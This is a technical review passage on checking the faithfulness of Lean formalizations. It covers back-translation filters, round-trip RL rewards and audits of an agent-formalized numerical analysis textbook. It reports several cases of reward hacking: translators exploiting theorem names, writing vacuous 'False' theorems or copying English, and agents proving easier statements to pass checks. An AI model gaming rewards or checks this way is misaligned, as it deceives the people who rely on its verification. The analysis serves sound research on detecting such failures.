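*Herald* (2024) adopted the Lean Workbook checks to evaluate a translator, and counted a problem as a success if any of 128 translations passed. Allowing this many attempts makes a false success more likely. If each unfaithful translation had an independent 1% chance of passing, a problem with no faithful translation among the 128 would still count as a success 72% of the time. After a human evaluation, *Herald* acknowledges that the checks are not perfectly accurate, but describes them as common practice and one of the few practical options at scale.

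Like Lean Workbook, *FMC* (2025) compiles each translation, translates it back and compares the result with the original. But it returns failures to the translating model with an explanation, whereas Lean Workbook relied on experts. This could keep some of the hard problems that a plain filter discards, but it also gives the model more chances to produce a wrong translation that passes.

*CriticLean* combines feedback from the Lean compiler with a critic model that judges whether the statement has the right meaning. The first version of its collection had 285,957 problems. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark in applied mathematics, has a language model compare the Lean directly with the original problem. At least two Lean experts then review every item, whether or not the model flagged it, so they can catch errors that would be missed if only failures were sent to people. *CAM-Bench*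 (2026) divides each problem into blocks by role and translates them one at a time, repairing compilation errors and errors of meaning as it goes.

Other projects reuse data that has already been filtered. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) lists seven stages of data preparation, including compilation, deduplication and quality filtering, but does not name back-translation among them. Its 20,000 training examples include 2,000 from Lean Workbook, so errors that the 2024 filter missed can still affect new models.

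Careful human checking remains slow. For *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formalized 430 graduate algebra exercises. They found that they could largely automate the translation, but confirming that the Lean matched the English was still the most laborious part.

All of these pipelines are for mathematics. MMA did include some statements about programs, because the Isabelle library it drew on covers software, hardware and cryptography, but GPT-4 only translated them into English and nobody filtered the results. Amster and colleagues apply back-translation to Dafny contracts to measure how well it detects errors, rather than to select training data. A filter for program specifications could also use test cases, which, as Li and colleagues note, mathematical statements lack.

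## Training a Lean translator to survive its own back-translation

Lean Workbook used back-translation to choose which statements to train on. In a Stanford course project in March 2026, Shebzukhov used it to train the translator directly. One language model turns a mathematical statement into Lean, a second turns the Lean back into English, and the first gets a higher reward the closer that English is to the original.

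A reward changes what the translator writes, whereas a filter only selects from statements it already writes. If a feature of the Lean raises the score without making the statement more faithful, training will make that feature more common.

### One group of eight

The project began with Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, and FineLeanCorpus, the CriticLean project's collection of English–Lean pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on 74,700 pairs taught the model to reproduce the given Lean, which produced a translator f. Shebzukhov trained a second model, g, to translate Lean into English, and kept it fixed from then on. The reward for a statement s is

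r = cos(e(s), e(g(f(s))))

where e is the embedding from a small general-purpose sentence model. The average of this score over a test set is the "mean cycle consistency".

The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each statement, f writes eight Lean versions. Each version's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

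The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Training makes versions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it penalizes the model for differing too much from the supervised model.

Take the statement "For every positive integer n, n/(n + 1) is less than 1." If n stays a natural number, the division rounds down and the theorem becomes 0 < 1, so a faithful version has to convert n to a rational or real number first. Here is a possible group, with invented rewards:

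| Version | Division | Theorem's name | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rounds down | describes the problem | 0.96 | +1.6 |
| 2 | exact | describes the problem | 0.92 | +1.2 |
| 3–6 | rounds down | neutral | 0.80 each | 0 |
| 7 | exact | neutral | 0.68 | −1.2 |
| 8 | rounds down, "positive" missing | neutral | 0.64 | −1.6 |

The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so version 1 gets (0.96 − 0.80) / 0.10 = 1.6. Training would encourage the two versions with descriptive names, one of which is wrong, and discourage version 7, even though it is faithful. Version 7 might score poorly because its back-translation mentions the conversion to a rational number, which the original doesn't mention.

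Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If four rewards were 0.949 and four were 0.951, the advantages would still be −1 and +1. So once most versions score well, a slight change in wording can affect training as much as a serious error did earlier.

### A gain of 0.156

Shebzukhov compared two supervised models, one trained on problems in order of difficulty and the other on shuffled problems. Reinforcement learning then continued from the first, using 7,700 new statements. The tests used 700 held-out statements from FineLeanCorpus and 660 problems from PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. These are the mean cycle consistencies:

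| Model | FineLeanCorpus | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, before fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| 2B, supervised, shuffled | 0.519 | 0.432 |
| 2B, supervised, by difficulty | 0.513 | 0.422 |
| 2B, reinforcement learning | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| 9B, supervised, by difficulty | 0.585 | 0.548 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.156 on FineLeanCorpus and 0.139 on PutnamBench, far more than chance would explain. The order of the problems made no detectable difference.

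The paper doesn't report how many statements compiled, or any independent measure of faithfulness. Its only other measure is cross-entropy, which measures how well a model predicts each next token of the reference Lean. This worsened slightly, from 0.680 to 0.691, which Shebzukhov takes as a sign that formalization quality hardly suffered. But a model that predicts the reference Lean well can still write unfaithful statements.

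The reported score is also the training reward, so the gain mainly shows that training succeeded in optimizing the reward. It would be evidence of better formalization only if the score still tracked faithfulness after training had raised it. Shebzukhov acknowledges that reusing the back-translator for testing may inflate the absolute scores, but argues that the back-translator's errors affect all the models equally. However, only one of the models was trained against this back-translator, so the comparison between models is biased too.

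The average reward rose from 0.82 to 0.88 during training, yet the starting model scored only 0.513 on held-out statements from the same corpus. This gap is unexplained. Harder test problems are unlikely to be the reason, because scores varied little with difficulty.

### The same formula with a better name

The examples in the appendix suggest that much of the gain came from the back-translator writing English instead of copying the Lean code. The appendix shows both 2B models' outputs for nine statements. The back-translator copied the supervised model's Lean in all nine cases, but it wrote English for seven of the reinforcement-learning model's outputs.

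For example, both models wrote the same formula for an identity about sums of binomial coefficients. The supervised model named the theorem `Nat.choose_sum`, and the back-translator copied the Lean, which scored 0.311. The other model named it `sum_of_binomial_coefficients`, and the back-translator wrote an English sentence that scored 0.923.

Across these examples, back-translations that copy the Lean average 0.34 and those in English average 0.92. At those averages, switching from copying to English on about 27% of the test statements would produce the whole gain of 0.156, even if every formula stayed the same. The examples are hand-picked, so this is only an illustration. In one of them, the formula does follow the original more closely, because it restores a condition that the supervised model had dropped.

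### Raising the score without becoming faithful

Shebzukhov observed that reinforcement learning produced more meaningful names, which helped the back-translator recover the original. Neutral names, which Clover used, would remove this help. A model could also copy the whole English problem into a comment, and the statement would still compile because Lean ignores comments. None of the printed outputs does this, and deleting comments first would prevent it. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which also trains Lean translators by reinforcement learning, deletes them.

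The 9B model wrote English instead of Lean in all nine of its printed outputs, yet still outscored the supervised 2B models on average. The main text attributes its higher score to the model's size. This model had only supervised training, so the reward didn't cause the behaviour, but it would have encouraged it. A compiler would reject such outputs, and Shebzukhov names compiler feedback as the most important next step.

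Wrong or vague formal statements can still read back well. One Putnam problem is to prove that 1 − a/b − c/d is greater than 1/1983³ under certain conditions. The reinforcement-learning model used natural numbers, so every fraction rounds down and the conclusion becomes 1 > 0. The back-translation restored the ordinary fractions and scored 0.988. Another statement, about the area of a right triangle, contains `1/2 * a * b` with whole-number division. This makes the area 0 and reduces the statement to the false claim that 0 is not a perfect square, yet it scored 0.952. The corpus's reference has the same mistake.

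A compiler would accept both statements. Trying to prove and disprove each one would help catch the mistakes, because the first is suspiciously easy to prove and a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 refutes the second. The supervised model had already made both mistakes, so reinforcement learning didn't introduce them.

Sometimes an error is visible in the English but not in the embedding score. In another problem, the task was to find the smallest integer with a certain property, and the model filled in 1993 instead of the correct 3987. The back-translation repeated 1993, but the score was still 0.937. A model could also learn to write vague statements by leaving out conditions that barely affect the embedding, though the printed examples don't show training doing this. A judge that checks each condition separately could catch many such omissions.

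A back-translator can guess the original problem from a faulty Lean translation. One problem asks for a proof that every nonnegative integer k equals a² + b² − c² for some positive integers a < b < c. The back-translator saw only the Lean, yet its output matched the original word for word and scored 1.000. But the Lean statement differs from the original because subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0. For k = 0, the values 1, 2 and 3 therefore satisfy the Lean version, while the original requires values such as 3, 4 and 5. Shebzukhov describes such verbatim matches as reward hacking.

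The theorem's name, `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k`, must have made this guess easier, though a back-translator can also guess by recognizing a well-known formula. A direct test is to plant errors in correct statements and see whether the English changes. Keeping the back-translator fixed at least stops it from getting better at guessing during training. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lacks this protection because it uses one model in both directions and trains it on the return trip, rewarding it for matching the source's characters and words.

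### What a compiler and a judge each prevent

Huang and colleagues give the translator a reward of 1 if its statement compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the English, and 0 otherwise. They also tried removing each check. Without the judge, the translator learned to write a theorem whose whole claim was `False`. All its outputs compiled, but none matched the problem. Without the compiler, it learned to copy the English problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of those outputs, but only 0.27% compiled.

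With both checks, names can still promise more than the formulas deliver. One problem concerns a differentiable complex function f whose imaginary part is constant. A typical output from the full method has a hypothesis called `h_im_constant`, which contains this condition:

f(z) = f(w) → Im f(z) = Im f(w)

This is true of every function, because equal numbers have equal imaginary parts. Another hypothesis, `h_f_holomorphic`, requires every set of complex numbers to be open, which is false. No function can satisfy it, so the theorem is vacuous.

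GRPO can also amplify a judge's occasional mistakes. The judge used in training, DeepSeek-V3, accepted about 6.5% of deliberately altered statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. If eight unfaithful statements each had an independent 6.5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 41% of the time. If only one passed, it would get an advantage of 2.65, so training would strongly reinforce an unfaithful translation.

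Huang and colleagues looked for signs that this had happened by reviewing 100 samples from their model and 100 from an earlier one. Among statements that compiled, people accepted 38.8% of their model's and 25.0% of the earlier model's, while a language model accepted 50.4% and 37.4%. The language model's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, which suggests that training didn't exploit it. Reviewing the same model before and after training would have been more convincing than comparing two different models.

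### ReForm: rewarding the criticism as well

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a Lean statement, criticize how well it matches the English, and revise it until the model finds no more errors. The model receives a reward of 1 if the final statement compiles and CriticLean-14B, a specialized judge, accepts it. It also receives a separate reward for each criticism that another model, Qwen3-235B, considers accurate. Without this second reward, the model could learn to approve everything it writes.

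A step's return combines its own reward with a discounted share of what follows:

Gₜ = clip(rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, r_min, r_max)

The discount γ is at most 1, and the clipping keeps the return within the range of a single reward. Without clipping, a long series of accurate criticisms could earn a higher return than one correct statement. Removing the clipping lowered the 8B model's score on PutnamBench from 57.3% to 48.9%. Removing reinforcement learning altogether lowered the score to 49.4%.

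The 8B model averaged 64.3% over four benchmarks when judged by Qwen3-235B, against 49.5% for the strongest earlier model of its size. Chen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with CriticLean-14B, which they call independent, but it had supplied the training reward. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, because it had rewarded the criticisms during training.

The judges are also fallible. On 859 statements labelled by experts, CriticLean-14B was right 79.1% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it accepted about a third of the unfaithful statements, so a model could find many wrong answers that pass. However, people who reviewed the 8B model's outputs accepted 86.1% on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the 87.7% and 65.6% accepted by the judge Qwen3-235B. These reviews are much better evidence of faithfulness than a rising reward, although similar acceptance rates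 don't mean that the people and the judge accepted the same statements.

### Rewards for program and hardware specifications

No example has turned up of a model being trained with a round-trip reward to write program or hardware specifications, but round trips have been used for other purposes. *EquivSVA* (2026) describes an earlier system that translated hardware assertions into English and back to check their consistency. Before reinforcement learning begins, *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes hardware code in English, regenerates the code from that description, and keeps the pairs in which the original and regenerated code behave alike.

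Translators into formal languages can also be trained with other rewards. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which translates requirements into temporal logic, rewards output that parses and subtracts a penalty for the repairs it needs. Neither measure shows that the formula matches the requirement. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) trains a model to write hardware assertions and uses a verifier to test whether they are equivalent to a reference. That reference must be trusted, and the triangle problem shows that references can be wrong.

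*SpecRL* (2026) instead uses tests to reward Dafny specifications for completeness. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in Lean, where a postcondition often can't run as written. When it can't, the model writes a second, executable version, and the tests run on that. Judges also check whether the specification matches the problem. A specification gets a partial reward for getting partway through the checks, but one that merely restates the algorithm gets only 0.1, and one that hard-codes the test answers gets nothing.

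A model could still write a good executable version alongside a faulty original. Wang and colleagues checked for this after training and proved the two versions equivalent for 99.2% of accepted outputs. However, reviewers found nine misunderstandings shared by both versions among the 300 problems in the project's test set.

On Verina, a separate benchmark with expert-written specifications, reinforcement learning raised the 9B model's success rate from 34.9% to 73.7% with one attempt per problem. Reviewers confirmed 90 of 100 specifications that the project's checks had accepted. The other ten all wrongly defined which inputs were valid.

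## Reading formal theorem statements back into mathematics

A coding agent can now formalize much of a textbook, writing both the theorem statements and their proofs. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, confirms only that each proof establishes its statement. An agent that can't prove a textbook theorem may prove an easier one instead and still pass this check. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between the Lean statements and the textbook theorems by translating the Lean back into mathematical English.

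### An agent and a textbook

The book was John Butcher's *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, whose subject is almost entirely missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The agent worked in cycles in which one model planned the next task, another edited the Lean files, and a third scored the changes for progress. A fourth model gave advice after four consecutive cycles without progress. The planner and editor were both Claude Opus 4.6.

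Each cycle also had to pass automatic checks. The edited files had to compile, and the number of `sorry` placeholders for missing proofs normally couldn't rise. None of these checks compared the Lean code with the book, so the agent could pass them by assuming the difficult part of a proof as an extra hypothesis instead of leaving a gap.

The agent wrote Lean versions of 96 of the book's 175 statements. According to the paper's text, 84 had complete proofs and 12 still contained a `sorry`, but one of the paper's tables shows none with a `sorry`. The audit covered 95 statements.

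### Two questions and three scores

The back-translator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received a statement's Lean text, its name, and whether it was a definition, theorem or lemma, but not the book's wording. It was prompted to write the statement "as it would appear in a textbook", with every hypothesis included and no Lean terminology.

A judge from a different model family, gpt-oss-120b, then compared this English with the book's. It had to decide whether each statement implied the other:

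| Does the back-translation imply the textbook statement? | Does the textbook statement imply the back-translation? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3, faithful |
| Yes | No | 2, stronger |
| No | Yes or no | 1, different |

Because any two true theorems strictly imply each other, Meek and colleagues also require the statements to be similar in meaning.

They accept scores of 2 and 3, since a stronger theorem still proves the one in the book. Theorem 406C, for example, states that constants C and D exist for which a certain error bound holds. The Lean version is stronger because it also gives formulas for both constants.

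The judge makes an exception for theorems that the agent split into cases. Separate Lean theorems for x < 0 and x ≥ 0 together prove a claim about every x, so the judge considers them jointly and can award a 3. However, under the prompt, the judge also awards a 2 when the cases cover only part of the book's range. This contradicts the reason for accepting a 2, because theorems for x < 0 and x = 0 prove nothing about positive x.

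### What an extra hypothesis costs

Take the theorem that if every eigenvalue of a square matrix A has absolute value below 1, then the powers A, A², A³ and so on approach zero. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which A scales some vector without otherwise changing its direction.) Suppose the agent adds the hypothesis ‖A‖ < 1, where the norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The proof now takes one line:

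‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ ‖A‖ᵏ → 0

This version is true, and Lean will accept it, but it doesn't cover the matrix with rows (½, 10) and (0, ½). Both its eigenvalues are ½, yet it sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, ½), so its norm is above 10. Its powers still approach zero. The top right entry of the kth power is 20k/2ᵏ, which is 10 for the first two powers and about 0.2 for the tenth. But proving this for every such matrix requires the argument the agent avoided.

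An accurate back-translation would include both conditions. The textbook theorem implies this version but not vice versa, so this version scores 1. The direction is easy to get wrong because a theorem with more conditions can sound stronger. The judge's prompt warns against this mistake, but elsewhere it lists "missing hypotheses" as a reason for the lowest score, even though a theorem that needs fewer hypotheses proves more.

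Definitions need a stricter standard than theorems. If the agent defines "stable" too narrowly, the theorem "every stable method converges" becomes weaker because it covers fewer methods, while "every method of this type is stable" becomes stronger. A definition therefore has to match the book's exactly, but the audit scored definitions and theorems by the same rules.

### Thirty-eight failures among 95 statements

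The round trip rated 44 statements faithful, 13 stronger and 38 different, so two-fifths of the statements had compiled but failed the audit. A direct judge, which compared the Lean with the book, rejected 40. Both methods rejected 26 statements, the direct judge alone rejected 14, and the round trip alone rejected 12. They agreed on 72.6% of the statements, compared with about 52% if each had rejected the same number at random.

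Meek and colleagues found three recurring defects:

- **Missing parts.** Definition 312A introduces three related quantities, but the Lean defines only one.
- **Added hypotheses.** The Lean version of Theorem 514A requires a bound on a matrix norm that the book doesn't mention.
- **Restricted ranges.** Theorem 550A covers matrices of every size n, but the agent proved seven separate theorems, for n from 1 to 7.

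*From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), about a probability textbook, warns of similar defects, including an extra hypothesis that hides the difficult part of an argument.

An accurate English translation would reveal all of these. But the round-trip judge's prompt includes restricting n to 1 through 7 as an example of what to reject, so its verdict on Theorem 550A is weak evidence of whether it would detect a restriction in another theorem.

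Two of the paper's authors checked the direct judge by regrading ten statements it had accepted and ten it had rejected. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the rejections. Because the sample is so small, as many as a quarter of the judge's acceptances could still be wrong.

Both disagreements concerned a Lean convention. The book calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition, `PowerBounded M a`, means that the particular number M bounds the powers of a. The judge took M for an extra condition, but theorems that use the definition can recover the book's meaning as long as they add "there is an M".

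Nobody did the same check for the round trip, so it isn't clear how many of its 38 rejections were real defects.

Meek and colleagues also audited two other projects, and the round trip rejected 19% of RepoProver's statements and 26% of M2F's. For M2F, nearly all the "textbook" English came from comments that M2F had generated, so the result mostly measures whether its Lean matches its comments. *M2F* (2026) reports that a human expert compared the theorems in its textbook evaluation with the source and found none that needed changing. Human reviewers can miss errors too. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tested translations of 227 textbook statements, most reviewers accepted at least three that Lean showed to be unfaithful.

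### Solving an easier problem

Public collections of formal problems contain many similar errors. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. Sixteen had been impossible to prove, and many others were easier than the original problems.

One problem asks for x in the endlessly nested square root √(x + √(x + …)) = 9. The answer is 72, but the Lean theorem stated only that 9 = √(x + 9), which leaves out the last step of solving for x. A literal back-translation would have shown this omission.

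Ospanov and colleagues classed 45 of the test problems as excessively simplified. Goedel-V2, the strongest prover they tested, solved 42 of these before the corrections and 36 afterwards. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, solved 21 before and 10 afterwards.

They also compared the back-translation check from *Herald* with the judgments of Lean experts. With 128 attempts per problem, the Herald translator passed the check on 97.5% of the test problems, while the experts judged it correct on 62.7%. The comparison is uneven, because the experts reviewed only the first translation that compiled. With one attempt per problem, the check was stricter than the experts. It accepted 58.6% of another translator's outputs, while the experts accepted 88.1%, so it must have rejected at least a third of the translations they considered correct.

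Formalizing an unsolved problem too weakly or too strongly can make a result worthless. A proof of the formal statement settles the intended question only if the formal statement implies the intended one, and a disproof settles it only if the intended statement implies the formal one.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Its contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements, including these:

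| Intended question | Faulty version | Would accurate English reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 1054: does f(n)/n take arbitrarily large values? | A misplaced bracket made it ask whether f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n | Yes |
| Green 58: for large N, must two big enough sets of numbers up to N have a composite number among their sums? | It included every N from 1 up | No, because the source doesn't say "for large N" |
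| Erdős 918: is there a certain infinite graph whose smaller subgraphs need at most countably many colours? | It required exactly countably many | No, because a published version has the same wording |

The faulty question in Erdős 1054 has an easy answer, because each f(n)/n is finite, but a back-translator might miss the bracket and write the familiar question instead. In Green 58, N = 1 is a counterexample, because both sets can be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. For Erdős 918, trivial solutions from comments on the Erdős problems website and from DeepMind's prover AlphaProof exposed the mistake.

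Erdős Problem 728 shows how comparing a back-translation with its source can miss an omission in the source. The problem asks for numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n. If ε is below 1, setting b = n makes both sides of the divisibility condition equal to a!n!, so any large enough a works. The source had left out an upper limit on a + b that rules this out, so an accurate back-translation would have matched the source.

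*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, settled one version of the problem before people had agreed on which version was intended. Participants in an online forum later identified the intended version, and an AI-generated proof of it followed.

Aristotle had earlier proved a version of Erdős 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that Erdős had posed two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that the proof was very short, which he thought unlikely for most interesting problems. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a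 known result. The Lean statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proof didn't use it.

The mathematician John Baez mentions that Aristotle also found a trivial proof of Erdős 480 because of a formalization error.

### Familiar names with wrong definitions

In Erdős 1054, the mistake was in the statement itself. A statement can also be wrong because of a definition it uses, such as the faulty `Sorted` that accepted every list.

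One of the definitions fixed in *Formal Conjectures* was `HasOddCoeffs`, which should mean that all of a polynomial's coefficients are odd. The original version required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. No polynomial satisfied this, because in Lean every power above a polynomial's degree, such as x² in 1 + x, has coefficient 0, which is even. Any theorem that assumed `HasOddCoeffs` was therefore vacuously true, but its English translation, beginning "if all the coefficients of f are odd", would have looked normal.

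Another faulty definition concerned groups with polynomial growth, in which the number of elements reachable in at most n steps is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The integers should qualify, because steps of 1 in either direction reach 2n + 1 numbers, which is at most 3n for every positive n. But the definition also applied the bound at n = 0, where one element is reachable and C·nᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. Lean evaluates 0⁰ as 1, so the bound can hold at n = 0 when d = 0, but then the number of reachable elements can never exceed C for any n. The definition therefore excluded every infinite group.

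Sometimes the misleading definition is in Mathlib. In one miniF2F problem, the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3, and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version uses `r^(1/3:ℝ)` for the cube root. For a negative number, Mathlib defines this power as the real part of a complex root, so the "cube root" of −8 is 1 instead of −2. If r is about −143.6, its Lean cube root is about 2.618, which satisfies the condition, but r³ + 1/r³ is about −3 million. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that a negative counterexample exists, which showed that the theorem was unprovable. Translating the Lean expression back as "the cube root of r" would have seemed correct despite this error.

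*Formal Conjectures* attributes 103 of its 291 errors to misunderstandings of how Lean represents types and operations, which an English translation can easily hide. Another 140 came from misrepresenting the source, for example with a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis, and an accurate translation is more likely to expose those. In 39 cases, the source itself had a gap or mistake.

### When the theorem is famous

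A back-translator may also recognise a theorem and write down the version it knows. Consider this attempt at Goldbach's conjecture:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : Even n) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by sorry
```

A formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture that omits the condition "greater than 2" is false, because 2 is even and the smallest sum of two primes is 4. A model that recognises the conjecture might still translate the statement as "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes", which adds the missing condition. A judge comparing this translation with the original conjecture would then give it full marks.

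When an agent has already proved a famous theorem, the more likely danger is that the formal statement has an extra hypothesis and the translator leaves it out because the usual version doesn't have it.

Meek and colleagues didn't test for this, and may have encouraged it by prompting for textbook wording. One could test for it by making the same kinds of changes to famous and obscure theorems and comparing how often the back-translations change.

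### Opening up the definitions

The back-translator in the numerical-analysis audit received only the statement under review, so its readings of the project's own definitions were guesses based on their names. A simple remedy is to replace each name with its definition before translation. `HasOddCoeffs f` would then become "for every i = 0, 1, 2, …, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd". A reader still has to remember that the coefficients above the highest power in f are zero, but can at least see from the sentence that i has no upper limit.

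Expanding every definition would make the English unreadable, because Mathlib builds even the real numbers from sequences of fractions. A reasonable compromise is to expand only the project's own definitions and add notes about library operations that behave unexpectedly, such as powers of negative numbers. Someone could also review each definition's translation once and reuse it wherever the definition appears. This review matters most for definitions that many theorems share. *FormaTheoria* (2026) warns that later formalizations may rely on a wrong translation.

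Small test theorems can catch errors that a reader would miss. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition, and it now contains 2,144 such tests. Tests that 1 + x has only odd coefficients and that the integers have polynomial growth would both have failed under the faulty definition. Automated provers also try to prove and disprove statements throughout the collection, and people inspect the results.

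These methods still need people who know the mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) took most of its statements from *Formal Conjectures* and generated the other 18 automatically. One of its authors then compared each of these 18 with the original problem.

Even a reviewed collection can contain many errors. An audit of 100 statements from the first fixed release of *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

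## Hiding the requirement from the translator: Mathesis and claimcheck

The numerical-analysis audit couldn't show whether its round trip or its direct judge was more accurate, because nobody had labelled all the statements by hand. Two other experiments ran both methods on labelled statements, with opposite results.

### A round trip that rejected half the faithful statements

In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a system that formalizes problems from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and tries to prove them in Lean. They needed a way to discard bad formalizations, so they compared three checks, with DeepSeek-V3 in every role. The conference version (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives more details. The Herald translator wrote 98 Lean statements, and three experts labelled each one independently. They agreed on 80 and discussed the other 18 until they reached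 a consensus.

The direct judge received the problem and the Lean together, with four criteria and an instruction to reason step by step. In the round trip, the model translated the Lean into English and then compared this with the problem. These are the results:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

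Precision is the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the method accepts. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The round trip's low recall here means that it rejected faithful statements. The 2025 version of the paper wrongly attributes the low recall to missed inconsistencies.

The paper doesn't give the number of faithful statements, but its accuracy figures for variants of LeanScorer imply about 55. On that estimate, the direct judge accepted all the faithful statements and about 20 of the 43 unfaithful ones. The round trip accepted only half of the faithful statements, but it also accepted only about two of the unfaithful ones.

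F1 doesn't count correct rejections, which puts a strict method at a disadvantage. Accepting all 98 statements would score 0.72, better than the round trip's 0.65. Macro recall, the measure Amster and colleagues use for claimcheck, averages the share of faithful items accepted and the share of unfaithful items rejected, so accepting everything scores 50%. By this measure, the direct judge gets about 77% and the round trip about 73%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 98 statements.

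The acceptance rule also made the round trip look worse. Each method ran four times and accepted a statement only if all four outputs agreed. The direct judge lost no faithful statements to this rule, but one bad back-translation was enough to make the round trip reject a statement. If the attempts were independent, a single round trip would have accepted 84% of the faithful statements, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. On the same assumption, a single attempt would give both methods an F1 of about 0.76, and the round trip would have higher macro recall, at 69% versus 59%. Repeated attempts by one model are far from independent, so the real single-attempt figures probably lie between these and the published ones.

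The round trip may be better than the direct judge for filtering a translator's output. On the whole set of gaokao problems, LeanScorer passed only a quarter of Herald's statements that compiled, so the 98 statements apparently included a higher share of faithful ones than Herald's usual output. If a quarter of the statements were faithful and the error rates stayed the same, 78% of those that passed the round trip would be faithful, compared with 42% of those that passed the direct judge.

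### Matching one condition at a time

LeanScorer beat both methods without translating anything back. One model call lists the problem's conditions and conclusions without access to the Lean statement. Another compares each item with the Lean statement and labels it a match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency, and a formula turns the labels into a score. With four items, one minor inconsistency gives a score of 0.75 and two give 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6.

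*Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) reports that LeanScorer agreed with people better than a plain direct judge did when both used DeepSeek-V3.2. *FormalRx* (2026) reports reproducing LeanScorer's original results.

Item-by-item matching can still miss a theorem that has the right parts in the wrong places. Some translators put a problem's conclusion among the hypotheses and left `True` as the statement to prove. LeanScorer occasionally passed such theorems because every condition and conclusion appeared somewhere in them. A literal back-translation would have ended with something like "prove that true is true", making the error hard to overlook.

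LeanScorer's precision also depends on which translator wrote the statements. The Mathesis project's translator was trained partly on a direct judge's approval. Experts reviewed 50 of its gaokao statements that LeanScorer had passed and accepted 35 (70%). After the translator had a final stage of training, they accepted 39 of 50 (78%). Both rates are well below the 94% for Herald's statements.

### The wrong end of an array

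Both baselines in Mathesis were quick adaptations of earlier methods. Amster and colleagues instead built claimcheck around blind back-translation, in which the translator never sees the requirement. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 translates the formal text into English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the translation with the requirement, without seeing the formal text.

One example is `remove_front`, a method that should remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. Its contract requires `a` to have at least one element and has this postcondition:

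```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A Dafny slice `a[i..j]` starts at position i and stops just before position j. For [7, 8, 9], the contract therefore requires [7, 8], but the requirement calls for [8, 9]. The slice should have been `a[1..]`.

Haiku wrote that c contains the elements from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, and added that this means "all elements except the last one". Sonnet compared this description with the requirement and reported that the contract removes the wrong element.

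The check succeeded because of that added remark. Without it, most people would take "from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`" to mean the whole array, since position `a.Length - 1` holds the last element. Haiku described the slice correctly even though it also had the method's name, which reveals almost as much as the requirement does.

Haiku's prompt lists structures that carry no meaning, such as a double negation, to leave out of the translation. Sonnet's prompt lists rewrites that don't change a claim, along with common kinds of mismatch. An earlier version included instructions for the judge to be strict and to flag a mismatch when in doubt, but the current one instead has the judge decide whether the texts express the same guarantee.

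### Rewriting a specification without changing it

To test claimcheck, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts. The Dafny pairs come from CloverBench. The others are theorem statements from PutnamBench, which has many of the same competition problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, another proof assistant:

| | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
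| Original, faithful | 62 | 293 | 285 | 185 |
| Rewritten, still faithful | 118 | 338 | 325 | 248 |
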